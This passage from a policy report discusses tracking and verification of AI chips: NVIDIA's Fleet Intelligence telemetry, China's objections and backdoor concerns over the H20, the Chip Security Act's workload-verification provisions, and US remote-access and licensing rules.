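Some neoclouds' customers may object to the extra telemetry. A provider that has to run Fleet Intelligence may not be able to follow NVIDIA's advice to disable telemetry in sensitive settings. A narrower tool that sent only a chip's identity and a signed reply to each ping would be enough to find smuggled chips and would reveal much less.

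### China's objections

China has treated tracking as a security risk since the US government first discussed it in public. In late July 2025, the Chinese government summoned NVIDIA's representatives over US plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported the meeting a few days later, along with a US official's remark that the US government was discussing changes to software or to the chips.

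The Decoder reported that China's cybersecurity agency asked whether NVIDIA's products contained backdoors that would give the United States access, and that NVIDIA strongly denied that they did. By July 2026, China was also criticising the plan to put the Chip Security Act and the two other measures into the defence bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

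A ping that returns only a signature reveals little beyond a chip's location and whether it is switched on, but a Chinese buyer cannot easily confirm that the chip has no hidden functions. Publishing the Fleet Intelligence agent's code lets outsiders inspect the agent, but not the chip's firmware or circuits. The same concern about hidden functions led Aarne and Petrie to suggest that rival countries design verification hardware together.

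The United States can require location checks despite these objections because export controls do not need China's consent, but a treaty on training would need it. If China comes to regard any monitoring function in an American chip as a tool of espionage, it may be less willing to accept a sensor or a guarantee processor later.

### Rules about workloads

The EU's compute threshold is the closest thing in force to a rule about what chips do, but it relies on developers' own estimates.

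In the United States, the Senate version of the Chip Security Act would have given the Commerce and Defense departments a year to assess workload verification and methods of preventing tampering, including the costs and any new vulnerabilities. If the Commerce Department found further mechanisms appropriate, it could have required them within another two years, so a workload requirement could have come as late as three years after the bill became law. The House committee's version defines a mechanism with a narrower purpose, to show whether someone has diverted a chip.

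Rules on remote access may make workload checks necessary sooner. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access, arguing that companies could otherwise get around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A cloud provider can enforce a ban on particular customers by checking their identities and payments. If a rule instead allowed a customer to run models but not to train large ones, the provider would have to check what the customer was using the chips for.

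Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Depending on its terms, such a law could need the kind of on-chip licensing that Ansari says still requires research and development.
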